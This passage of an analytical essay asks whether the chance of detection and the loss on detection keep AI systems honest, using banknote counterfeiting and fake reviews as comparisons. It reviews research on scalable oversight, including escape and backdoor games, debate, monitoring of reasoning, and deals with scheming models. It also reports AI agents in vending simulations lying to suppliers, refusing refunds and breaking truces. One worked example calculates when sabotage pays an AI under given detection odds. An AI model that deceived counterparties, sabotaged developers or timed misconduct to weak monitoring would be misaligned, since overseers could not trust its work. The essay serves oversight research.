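| The note is worth more | Rises | Rises | Rises | Near zero for the smallest and largest notes |

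Harsher penalties, meaning a higher loss on detection (L), reduce forgery, but people respond by checking less, which lowers q. Making checking easier does not have this drawback.

The American record fits the first row of the table. After 1970, counterfeits found in circulation rose by about 75 percent relative to genuine notes, and the share of counterfeit money that got past the police and into circulation rose from roughly 10 percent to 80 percent. Cheap copying therefore weakened the defences, but counterfeiting started from a very low rate.

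Recent European figures, which count only detected fakes, are lower still. The European Central Bank reports 14 fakes per million genuine euro notes in 2025. Banque de France's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026) puts the total at about 444,000, a fifth fewer than the year before. The rate peaked at 64 per million in 2009 and fell to 12 in 2021, according to Delano's *554 000 counterfeit euro banknotes found in 2024*.

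People examine low-value notes much less carefully. The Federal Reserve checks worn and surplus notes from commercial banks, so the fakes it finds are ones everybody else missed. It finds a larger share of fake $1 notes than of fake $50 notes, even though low-value forgeries are usually the crudest. Much of an AI system's work is like a $1 note, because a user who gets forty short answers a day won't examine any of them closely.

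### What protects banknotes but not approval

A banknote is genuine if the central bank issued it, and anyone with another note can compare the two. Quercioli and Smith can therefore assume that people never reject a real note by mistake. Good advice has no original to compare it with, so people who become more suspicious of an AI will also reject more of its honest work.

Counterfeiting forces the United States to redesign its banknotes every seven to ten years. When Canada introduced multicoloured notes in the 1970s, the rate of fakes found in circulation temporarily fell by 93 to 99 percent, depending on the note, because forgers lacked the new printing technology and people could see the colours at a glance. Developers can change a test much faster than a central bank can redesign a note, but a new report format wouldn't stop a system that invents its reports. The city's own sensor is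 more like colour printing, because a busy official can easily look up the reading.

A counterfeit banknote faces a new check every time it changes hands. If each person catches one fake in five, only about 11 percent of fakes survive ten exchanges. A chatbot's answer, however, usually has one reader. People also check banknotes partly because they expect the next person to check, while an official who forwards an invented report to a colleague who won't read it has little reason to look closely.

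Courts can punish human forgers. The US Secret Service estimates that nearly 99 percent of counterfeiting arrests end in conviction, and a forger who spends too many fakes at once soon attracts attention. An AI that repeats one trick in a million conversations runs a similar risk, but punishment deters it only if it loses something it values.

Software with reliable tests has several of these protections, but advice about a quarrel has almost none. We therefore can't infer much from the low rate of counterfeit money about how often people would catch a chatbot that flattered them.

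### What checkers catch now

Some recent experiments measured q by planting errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers made some of an AI's scores for teaching videos wrong, then asked experts to review the scores. The experts caught 44 percent of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10 percent of the correct scores. If a system lost 200 when detected, as in the first invented example, those rates would deter it from faking whenever faking saved it less than (0.44 − 0.10) × 200 = 68.

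That estimate is generous, because a system can choose which errors to make. The experts caught 55 percent of four-point errors but only 29 percent of two-point errors. A system that kept its errors small would face a threshold of 38.

Checkers may not realise how much they miss. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) had 36 people work on programming tasks with an AI agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes obviously broken and sometimes wrong without visible signs. Participants often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. They ran generic checks that couldn't reveal the fault, or misread evidence of it. Better tools might help with the generic checks, but people also need to know when to use those tools.

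AI checkers have similar trouble. *Tampered ML* (2026) tested leading models on pairs of proposals for machine-learning experiments, identical except for a flaw planted in one, and the models missed many of the flaws. They tended to reward specific detail, clearly described procedures and conventional practice, even when the flaw was in those features. Real proposals are harder to judge because they can have several weaknesses and come without a sound version for comparison.

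### When the overseer is weaker

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied what happens to checking as the gap between the checker and the system grows. They had language models play four games in which an overseer, the "Guard", tries to stop an opponent, the "Houdini":

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify the sixth player, who is secretly eliminating them.
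- In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and the Guard has to pick the right one.
- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a malfunction in a working program, and the Guard inspects it.
- In Wargames, the Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, the Guard plays its monitor, and another model decides what happens.

Engels and colleagues gave each model an Elo rating, the measure used in chess, for each role. If the Houdini's rating is D points higher than the Guard's, the Guard's chance of winning is

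1/(1 + 10^(D/400)).

Equal ratings give the Guard a 50 percent chance, and a deficit of 400 points gives it one chance in 11.

They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, based on its rating in Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. In Debate and Wargames, more able models made better Guards but hardly better Houdinis. In Mafia, more able models were better in both roles, but ability helped the Guard more. Backdoor Code was the only game in which ability helped the Houdini more. Stronger models were mainly better at writing backdoors that worked, but those backdoors were no more likely to fool the Guard.

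If both sides improve together, q would rise in three of the four games, which is encouraging. The result is less encouraging for human overseers, because their ability stays roughly the same while the AI's grows.

A chain of overseers might help. A trusted model would check a slightly stronger one, which would then check a stronger one still, and every check would have to succeed. The following invented case uses the paper's formulas. Ability helps both roles equally, and the Guard has a 400-point advantage when the two sides are equally able:

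| Gap in general ability between first overseer and final system | Chance of success with one check | Chance of success with the best chain | Checks in that chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 91% | 1 |
| 400 | 50% | 58% | 2 |
| 800 | 9% | 33% | 4 |
| 1,200 | 1% | 19% | 6 |

The chain slows the decline but doesn't stop it. For the real games, Engels and colleagues estimated that the best chain succeeds 51.7 percent of the time in Debate at a gap of 400 points, 13.5 percent in Mafia, 10.0 percent in Backdoor Code and 9.4 percent in Wargames. The Debate figure is barely better than chance, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. Success generally falls further as the gap widens, towards 50 percent in Debate and below 10 percent in the other games.

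These estimates extend lines fitted to single games, since nobody ran the chains. The models also cheated because the researchers told them to, and models trained to cheat might do it better. How high the chance of detection needs to be also depends on the danger. A 10 percent chance would keep the strong system in the first invented example honest, because deterring it required only 7.5 percent. But 10 percent would be far too low for stopping an escape, because people might have no way to penalize a system once it had escaped.

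*FormalJudge* (2026) also found that AI judges became worse at spotting deception as the agents they watched grew larger, and that having the judges reason step by step didn't reliably help. Detection worked better when a language model picked out simple facts from the record of an agent's actions and a logic program drew conclusions from them. With this method, a judge with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) did well at spotting deception by agents with 72 billion. An agent that could falsify the record could presumably still mislead the judge.

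### Debate and other help from AI

Debate can also help people who know less than the debaters, because each side has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. After they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, the share who chose the correct claim rose from 41 to 58 percent. Among participants who questioned a single AI adviser assigned to argue for either the true or the false claim, accuracy went from 51 to 49 percent.

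The debate group started well below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so some of its improvement may be a return to the average. Its final nine-point lead is also uncertain because the groups were small (about 92 and 80 people, inferred from the percentages). Even at 58 percent accuracy, many people still believed the wrong debater.

Human judges did better when their judgements were combined. Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, and accuracy rose from 46 percent before the debate to 65 percent after it. Letting judges discuss the debate with one another added nothing. Several people checking separately can catch what one person misses, as with banknotes.

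Debate helped AI judges less. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72 to 48 percent.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests why the results vary. In its experiments, a strong model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic said whether the solution was right, and a weaker model gave the verdict. In three of the five pairings of strong and weak models, the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points when the critic was added. At a loss of 200, a rise in q of that size would add 14 to 20 to the expected cost of faking, about as much as the strong system saved by faking.

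The critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge tested the critic's claims. In the two pairings where debate failed, the judges did less of their own checking when they had a critic. One of them worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82 percent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one.

All the strong models were better at checking solutions than at producing them, even in the pairings where debate failed. That advantage is therefore not enough unless the judge benefits from it. But good help can take little effort, since a single critique worked as well as a longer debate. The experiments didn't include critics trying to mislead the judge, and a program could have verified every answer.

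Debate may also help during training, when a model has many chances to learn what fools its judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compared debate training with ordinary training on an AI judge's ratings. Accuracy eventually collapsed under ordinary training, but under debate training it reached a higher peak and stayed there. That matters most on tasks with no answer key, where developers can't tell when a collapse has begun. It is still unknown whether debate training works on such tasks.

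Other forms of help can make people worse at catching the AI's mistakes. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared small committees of people who answered questions with and without AI assistance. Overall accuracy hardly changed: it was 62.5 percent without assistance, 61.7 percent with one kind of assistance and 64.5 percent with another. But on questions the AI got wrong, accuracy fell from about 36 percent without assistance to 21 percent with it. The assisted committees also recognised fewer unsafe plans for AI agents. The comparison was observational, so the assistance may not have caused the whole difference, but the pattern is what one would expect if people adopted the AI's errors along with its correct answers.

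If the system that wrote a report on a bridge also helps the engineer review it, the engineer may miss the same problems the system missed or hid. A checker with different weaknesses would be safer, even if it were less accurate on average.

AI helps reviewers more when they can trace its claims to a document. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether court cases met the requirements for a judgment against someone who hadn't responded to a lawsuit. An AI assistant that cited the relevant passages raised their accuracy by 6 percent and cut the time they spent on each requirement by more than a quarter. In the banknote model, this kind of change reduces forgery because people can check more work for the same effort.

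### Reading the AI's reasoning

Many AI systems write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can search it for signs of cheating. This costs much less than sending an engineer to inspect a bridge, and it can reveal a plan before it causes damage. But it works only while the reasoning reflects what the system is doing. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor, which suggests that this check may become less reliable.

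Developers could also damage this check by training the system against it. If they penalise a system whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, it can avoid the penalty by stopping either the cheating or the mentions of it. Redwood Research's warning about training against observed misbehaviour applies here. Keeping some monitors out of training would help developers notice if the system still cheats but no longer mentions it.

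### Proof that a person is there

Another way to raise q is to check who is giving the approval. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital credential that lets people prove online that they are real without revealing who they are. A trusted issuer, such as a government office, would aim to give each person only one. Cryptography would let a website confirm that a visitor holds a valid credential and recognise them on a later visit, without learning their name or what they do on other sites.

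Requiring a credential from each user would make invented users much harder to create. To submit ten thousand false ratings, an AI would have to steal, rent or fraudulently obtain ten thousand credentials. The check the Los Angeles air regulator is considering for public comments could use such credentials.

But a credential shows only that a person is there, not that they judged freely, understood the work or wrote the comment. Wen and colleagues' models misled real evaluators, and the survey participants who pasted in text from elsewhere were also real people. Better identity checks might even lead an AI to put more effort into flattering or misleading real users, since inventing fake ones would no longer be worthwhile.

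### Measuring whether checks keep pace

To settle the dispute, researchers would have to repeat the same test with each new generation of models. The newest model would produce both honest and fake work, such as bridge inspection reports, after training that rewarded it for getting fakes past the checks. Researchers would mix the fakes into ordinary work without telling the checkers which reports were fake or how many. The checkers could use the best AI help available, and the researchers would record how many fakes the checkers caught, how often they rejected honest work and what each check cost.

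The time and money spent on checking matter because people can often keep q steady by spending more of either. Suppose checkers catch half the fakes from one model in ten minutes per report, but need twenty minutes per report to catch half the fakes from its successor. The detection rate hasn't changed, but maintaining it takes twice as long. If honest reports have meanwhile become cheaper to produce, checking one could cost more than writing it.

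Fakes would also have to be about as rare in the test as in real use, because people look harder when they expect to find something. Reliably distinguishing a 40 percent detection rate from a 50 percent rate takes nearly 400 fakes from each generation. If one report in fifty were fake, the checkers would have to read about 19,000 reports for each generation.

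## Does a stake in future dealings keep sellers and AI agents honest?

Because checks miss some fakes, honesty also depends on L, the loss a cheater suffers when caught. If the prospect of future dealings keeps sellers honest, as its defenders expect, sellers with valuable future business should cheat less than sellers with little to lose. We can test this on human sellers using online reviews, because many businesses depend on their ratings and can buy fake reviews.

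### Restaurants with a weak reputation

*Fake It Till You Make It* (Luca and Zervas, 2016) examines restaurant reviews on Yelp. Faking couldn't be observed directly, so the paper uses the reviews that Yelp's software had filtered out as suspicious, about 16 percent of the total. Restaurants were more likely to have suspicious favourable reviews when they had few reviews or had recently received bad ones. Chains had fewer suspicious favourable reviews than independent restaurants. Restaurants with more close competitors received more suspicious unfavourable reviews, presumably from those competitors.

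This fits the idea that a good reputation deters faking, since a restaurant with few reviews has little reputation to lose, but such a restaurant also gains more from each fake review. One fake five-star review raises the average of a restaurant with four reviews from 3 stars to 3.4, while the average of a restaurant with 400 reviews would barely move from 3. The evidence on chains also has two possible explanations. A scandal at one branch could hurt all the others, but reviews also matter less to a chain because its customers already know what they will get. Luca and Zervas favour the second explanation. The pattern therefore can't show how much of the honesty came from L and how much from a smaller benefit of faking.

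### The price of five stars

For *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021), research assistants joined private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruit reviewers, and identified about 1,500 products whose sellers were buying reviews. The reviewer buys the product on Amazon and posts a five-star review, and the seller then refunds the price through PayPal. For about 15 percent of the products, sellers also offered a cash payment, which averaged $6.24.

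A fake review therefore costs the seller roughly what the product costs to make, plus sales tax and the fees that PayPal and Amazon charge. The paper compares two products that both sell for $25, one costing $15 to make and the other $20. With an Amazon commission of 8 percent, its formula gives:

| Cost of making the product | Cost of one fake review | Profit on an ordinary sale | Extra sales needed to break even |
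|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | $19.40 | $8 | 2.4 |
| $20 | $24.40 | $3 | 8.1 |

If the first product costs less to make because it is worse, faking is a better investment for it than for the second. The formula also explains why He and colleagues didn't expect sellers to attack their rivals with fake reviews. An attacker would have to pay the full price of the rival's product, whereas anyone can criticise a restaurant on Yelp without eating there.

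The purchased reviews raised ratings and sales only temporarily. Products received about twice as many reviews a week, and their average weekly rating rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars before falling back within two to four weeks. Estimated sales rose from about 16 units a week to 20, partly because the paid reviewers also bought the product. Sales fell once sellers stopped recruiting reviewers.

Many sellers had also cut prices or advertised more at the same time. To separate these effects, He and colleagues used a mass deletion of reviews by Amazon in March 2020. Sellers who happened to start buying reviews around then got almost no increase in their number of reviews. Compared with their products, those of the other buyers improved their sales rank by about 31 percent. (The paper says 45.5 percent, but its estimate of −0.375 on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a fall of 31 percent.)

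Most of these sellers had future business to lose, because they had several products on Amazon and Amazon could ban them. But almost none were well-known brands, so they had invested little in the kind of brand name that Klein and Leffler thought would keep sellers honest. Well-known brands may have been rare in this group because they were more honest, or because they bought their reviews somewhere more private.

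Amazon caught many of the fakes, eventually deleting about 43 percent of all the reviews on these products, and the deletions seem well targeted. But half of them came more than 53 days after the review appeared, while the median recruiting campaign lasted six days. By then, the seller had already gained most of the benefit. Products also kept their improved position in Amazon's search results for at least two months after recruiting stopped. So q, which counts only detection in time to matter, was much lower than the deletion rate suggests, and L was often just the loss of some old reviews.

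An earlier economic model that He and colleagues discuss predicts that good sellers will buy the most fake reviews if each further rise in a product's rating adds more to demand than the last. Fake reviews would then resemble advertising, which good sellers use more in other models because their customers return or recommend the product. The evidence mostly contradicts this prediction. After sellers stopped buying reviews, the share of one-star reviews rose, and among products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days when recruiting began, it passed 20 percent within two months. The possibility of years of future sales didn't keep the sellers of these new products honest when fake reviews brought quick sales and the penalty came late.

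### A year with a vending machine

AI agents now face similar choices in simulations. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500, runs a simulated vending machine for a year, and is scored on its final balance. It orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to exploit it. In a second version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models with machines at the same location compete for customers. Andon Labs designed the benchmark to test whether models can run a business over a long period, but the records also show how the models treat those they deal with.

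In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 made just over $8,000 on average, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. According to Claude World, an unofficial site, the model told one supplier that it was a loyal customer buying more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, and got a 40 percent discount. It was actually also buying from the supplier's competitors, and it placed only one more order with that supplier.

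Deception didn't rise or fall steadily over the next few models. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported no deception by Opus 4.8, which also made less money than its predecessor. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was deceptive again in June, telling a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. Claude Opus 5 also invented competitors' quotes, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

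Three newer models all deceived suppliers in the September tests that Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes:

| Model | Average balance, running alone | Average balance in the Arena | How it deceived or cheated suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | Kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | Had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments |
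| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | Made up past prices and misrepresented agreed terms |

These figures don't show that dishonesty was profitable. Opus 5.5 deceived suppliers but made less than Opus 5's $11,182. The models differ in business skill as well as honesty, and each ran alone only five or six times. A better test would compare the same model's profit with and without an effective instruction to be honest.

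The agents had some reason to stay on good terms with a supplier, which could be useful to them for up to a year. But they were scored on their final balance, so a good relationship added nothing to their score once the year ended. Opus 4.6 placed only one more order with the supplier it had misled. If it expected to order only once more, it risked at most the discount on that order.

The low chance of detection was probably an even bigger weakness. A supplier can't easily tell whether a customer is buying elsewhere or whether a rival really quoted 50 cents for a bag of chips. When the chance of detection is close to zero, so is q × L, however long the relationship might last. These lies therefore don't refute the argument from repeated dealing, which applies only when lies can be detected.

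Refunds are different because customers always know when they don't get one, but a vending machine business loses little money when it loses one customer. In its review of the year, Opus 4.6 listed refusing refunds among its successes and credited it with saving hundreds of dollars. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 paid only $8.54 in refunds across six Arena runs. Public ratings might have changed this by letting disappointed customers warn others, as long as the agents couldn't buy five-star reviews.

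Repeated dealing among the agents produced some cooperation, as Opus 5 and its rivals agreed to truces in their price wars. Opus 5 broke 11 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. After breaking one truce with Kimi K3, Opus 5 kept quiet for a week while Kimi K3 faced low prices from both competitors, according to TechFeed. An agent that reliably kept these truces would have been a more trustworthy partner but worse for customers. In the September tests, none of the three models colluded.

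Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) described the model as "scared of getting caught", which may be the best evidence that the risk of detection matters. If that is right, part of the model's honesty came from the risk it perceived rather than from an aversion to lying, so it might behave worse where it perceived little risk. But the description is a brief impression, and Andon Labs didn't test it by varying the risk.

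The models may also treat a simulation as a game. Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Five days later, Andon Labs published less favourable results. TechFeed reports that Andon Labs' Petersson isn't reassured if a model lies only because it knows a business is simulated. People can tell a video game from real life, but nobody has shown that AI models can do so as reliably.

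### Games with a known number of rounds

Simple games give researchers more control over players' future dealings with each other. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and other models play two-player games for ten rounds. One was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by cheating, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. If a partner cheated once, GPT-4 never cooperated with it again, even when the partner went back to cooperating. GPT-4 was more forgiving when told that the other player sometimes made mistakes.

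The players knew they would meet again and could see every move, so a player who cheated would be seen and could lose out in later rounds. But the result is better evidence of how GPT-4 punishes than of whether fear of punishment keeps it honest. It also shows a drawback of punishing so harshly. If a customer who never forgives has a 2 percent chance each month of mistaking honest work for a fake, an honest seller has only a 36 percent chance (0.98⁵⁰) of still having that customer after 50 months.

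In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) asked whether models that reason before answering cooperate less. In one game, each player could keep 100 points or put them into a shared pool, which was then doubled and divided equally. GPT-4o contributed 96 percent of the time, but OpenAI's reasoning model o1 contributed 20 percent.

That game had a single round, so o1 risked no future dealings. In a group of four, a player who contributes 100 points gets back only 50, so each player does better by keeping the points, whatever the others do. The result is therefore about h, a model's own reluctance to take advantage of others, and suggests that reasoning may reduce it. If so, honesty in more capable models would depend more on q × L. Li and Shirado also ran repeated games with mixed groups, and groups with more reasoning models earned less overall.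 But players in a shared pool can punish a selfish member only by withholding points from everyone, which is a much weaker threat than a city's refusal to rehire one contractor.

Both studies used models that are now old and rewarded them with points they had no obvious reason to value. A model that cheats in such a game may not value the points it loses, or it may fail to predict that the other players will respond.

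### Offering a model something it wants

Developers could try to give a model a real stake by paying it for honesty. In early 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic tested this with Claude 3 Opus, which sometimes deceived experimenters when a task conflicted with its preferences. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes how they let the model object openly instead. In some versions, they also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose.

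Claude accepted more than 75 percent of the time when offered a deal, and the researchers paid the $4,000. But the money changed its behaviour no more than letting it take its complaint to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. Most of the change seems to have come from giving Claude an honest alternative, much as the coding models cheated less when they could stop and flag an impossible task.

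This doesn't show that payment never matters. Claude 3 Opus may have been indifferent to the donation, or it may have doubted that anyone would make it. Paying the money before the model had to decide would remove that doubt, and if payment still added nothing, indifference would be the more likely explanation. The donation was also a single reward with no further dealings attached, so the experiment didn't test the effect of repeated business.

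In later trials, researchers have had trouble finding out what to offer models. Claude Opus 4.6 generally denied having the easily satisfied preferences that Redwood Research hoped to satisfy. When Transformer's reporter asked Claude Opus 4.8 what it would want from a deal, it ranked human credibility above tangible rewards, but added that it couldn't tell whether its answer reflected anything real. Researchers can instead vary the offer and see which rewards change behaviour, which would also give a better estimate of L than asking the model.

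The same article warns that paying for evidence of scheming could encourage models to scheme. If developers offered $5,000 for each piece of evidence that a model had schemed against them, a model that learned about the offer could scheme, keep the evidence and sell it. Developers could pay only for conduct from before the announcement, but later models would then lose that incentive to confess.

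### A deal with a model that will soon be replaced

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes deals for a case where repeated dealing seems least likely to help. An early schemer is an AI that secretly works against its developers but is too weak to have more than a 1 percent chance of gaining lasting power. The AI also expects a more capable model to replace it soon. The developers would ask it to stop sabotaging their work, reveal security flaws and show how it could deceive them. In return, they would donate to a foundation that serves the AI's interests.

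The foundation is necessary because an AI can't sign an enforceable contract, but the foundation's trustees could. The AI would then have to trust the trustees more than it trusts the company. The trustees would hold most of the money until people could judge whether the AI had kept its promise, perhaps years later, with better tools for reading a model's motives.

The delay would let people check for sabotage with future tools that are much more likely to detect it. Suppose sabotage is worth 30 to the AI and the promised payment is worth 100 if it arrives. The AI thinks it has a 60 percent chance of being paid if it cooperates, and it values a payment years away at 90 percent of an immediate one. If its sabotage were found out, it would lose 0.6 × 0.9 × 100 = 54. If current tools have a 10 percent chance of exposing the sabotage, the average loss is only 5.4, so sabotage is the better choice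 for the AI. An 80 percent chance with future tools would raise the average loss to 43.2, making honesty the better choice. Honesty would then remain better as long as the AI thought its chance of being paid was above about 42 percent.

The deal therefore works around the last-round problem, but only for an AI that cares about what happens after it is no longer in use. The AI must also want something that people can provide without great expense or harm. An AI with a strong chance of taking power, or of building a successor that shares its goals, would have a better option than the deal. Redwood Research thinks many early schemers would not have such an option, because they cannot be sure the next model will want the same things.

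The hardest part of making a deal with an AI is getting it to trust its developers. An AI that admits it has been scheming gives them a reason to retrain it, and by default it will forget the negotiation while they remember what it revealed. Developers also routinely test models in fictional situations, so a real offer may look like another test. Redwood Research recommends promising to compensate models for what they disclose, and making some deals with immediate payment to build a record of keeping promises. Transformer describes a related proposal that AI companies mark real offers with a credible "honest" tag, which would help only if they never used the tag to deceive.

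The AI also has to keep its side of the deal, but it may be running in thousands of separate conversations. A promise made in one has no effect in the others if the model doesn't know about it there. The post suggests adding a summary of the deal to later prompts or, probably better, training the model on documents about it. Developers would also have to check that the model had been scheming, because an honest model might accept payment for stopping sabotage it had never committed.

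### Varying the future, the name and the risk

None of this evidence isolates the effect of a valuable future. Reviews on Amazon combined a long future with late detection, the vending agents could tell lies that suppliers couldn't check, and the single-round games had no future at all. A trial could vary three things separately in the same simulated business:

- the horizon, by telling the agent that it has three more rounds or that the business has no planned end
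- identity, by letting customers recognise the agent or giving it a new name every round
- detection, by inspecting none, some or most of its work

The repeated-dealing condition then makes a definite prediction. Using the earlier example, in which an honest job earns a margin of 10, the discount factor is 0.95 and faking saves 15, the average loss from faking (q × L) is:

| | No detection | 10% chance of detection | 60% chance of detection |
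|---|---|---|---|
| New name every round | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Same name, three more rounds | 0 | 2.7 | 16.3 |
| Same name, no planned end | 0 | 19 | 114 |

An agent that responds only to its stake should be honest in the three cases where the loss is above 15 and should fake in the other six. If it were honest in all nine, something other than future business would be keeping it honest. If it faked even when the average loss was 114, it either didn't value the future business or hadn't understood the risk. After each run, the researchers could check its understanding by asking how long it expected the business to last and how often it expected inspectors to catch a fake.

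The trial would also have to include many copies that share one reputation. Customers could judge all the copies together, while the researchers varied whether each copy was scored on its own sales or on the copies' combined sales. If scoring on combined sales made the copies more honest but sharing a reputation alone didn't, a company's reputation would deter its models from dishonesty only when training gave each model a reason to protect it.

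Such a trial would need far more runs than Vending-Bench uses. Reliably detecting a fall in the cheating rate from 50 to 30 percent would take about 90 independent runs in each condition. Counting each negotiation as a separate result wouldn't solve this, because an agent that adopts a policy of hiding duplicate shipments will hide many of them in the same run.
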